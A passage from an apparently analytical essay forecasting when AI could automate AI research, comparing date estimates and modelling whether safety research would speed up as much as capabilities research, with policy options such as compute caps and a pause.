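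| Match the group's full model to the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The dates agree fairly well, but the methods share much of their evidence. Several depend on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's own records, so an error in either source would affect more than one date. Lorica (2026) also points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. If judgment improves more slowly than performance on such tasks, the dates will be too early.

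The earliest date depends on an especially strong assumption. When Lifland and colleagues matched their model to the 1.7-fold speed-up, it implied that by September 2026 AI had about the research judgment of a typical researcher at an AI company. This estimate fits poorly with the models' near-chance results at choosing between research proposals, even allowing for the small size of TASTE and for better models that companies haven't released.

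Most of the simpler methods have the opposite fault, because they assume that AI will not speed up research any further. A company where AI already does much of the work will probably progress faster in 2027 than in a straight-line projection. This is the best reason to take a date in 2027 seriously, even if AI's judgment is currently well below a typical researcher's.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, but not far below. Davidson now expects full automation sooner than before, but he is less confident than the AI Futures Project that an intelligence explosion would follow and remains unsure whether it would. Full automation and an explosion need separate forecasts, since AI could replace human researchers in 2027 and then run into limits on computing power or ideas.

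### If safety research speeds up less

Faster AI research would be less worrying if safety research sped up equally. Suppose that at the present pace AI would become dangerous in six years and researchers would learn how to make it safe in five. If AI made both kinds of research three times as fast, the dangerous AI would arrive in 2 years and the safety methods in about 1.7. But if it made safety research only 1.5 times as fast, the safety methods would take 3.3 years and arrive 16 months after the dangerous AI, even though safety research had sped up.

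In general, let C and S be the years that capabilities and safety research need at the present pace, and let a and b be their speed-ups. Safety research finishes first only if:

b / a > S / C

In the example, b has to be more than five-sixths of a. If AI speeds up safety research later than most capabilities research, as forecast earlier, b/a will fall for a while. The harm depends on how long the gap lasts and how far AI advances in the meantime. A 16-month delay matters much more if AI makes several years of progress in that time.

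Some safety evidence also takes a fixed amount of time to collect. If a company releases a new model every six months, people can watch each one in use for six months before the next arrives. If faster research shortens that to two months, they have a third as long to notice problems, and additional AI labour can't give them more time. Lifland and colleagues warn that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher by the time they build one. They recommend an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement.

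Capabilities research might not speed up more than safety research, because safety research usually needs less computing power and a shortage of chips would slow it less. In the equation with exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for chips, ten times as much labour makes capabilities research 3.5 times as fast if the supply of chips is fixed. If a field of safety research depended on chips half as much, with exponents of 0.775 and 0.225, the same labour would make it 6 times as fast. The field would get that speedup only if it could make full use of AI labour, which it can't do while people have to judge most of the results.

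Greenblatt expects AI to be able to automate many weeks of well-specified safety research soon. The same skills would presumably also help with capabilities research that needs little computing power, so they would not favour safety by themselves. A company could favour safety by assigning more of its AI labour to it and moving people from capabilities research to designing safety evaluations. Researchers who spend less time on coding could make that move without slowing their old projects much.

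Governments could also limit computing power. One proposed treaty would cap the size of training runs, but its drafters assume that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, which would soon weaken the cap. If most of that fall has depended on larger training runs, as Forethought thinks likely, the cap would work for longer. Tadepalli's analysis also supports limiting the computing power used for research. Such limits would slow the experiments behind new capabilities, but most safety research could continue if the larger safety experiments were exempt.
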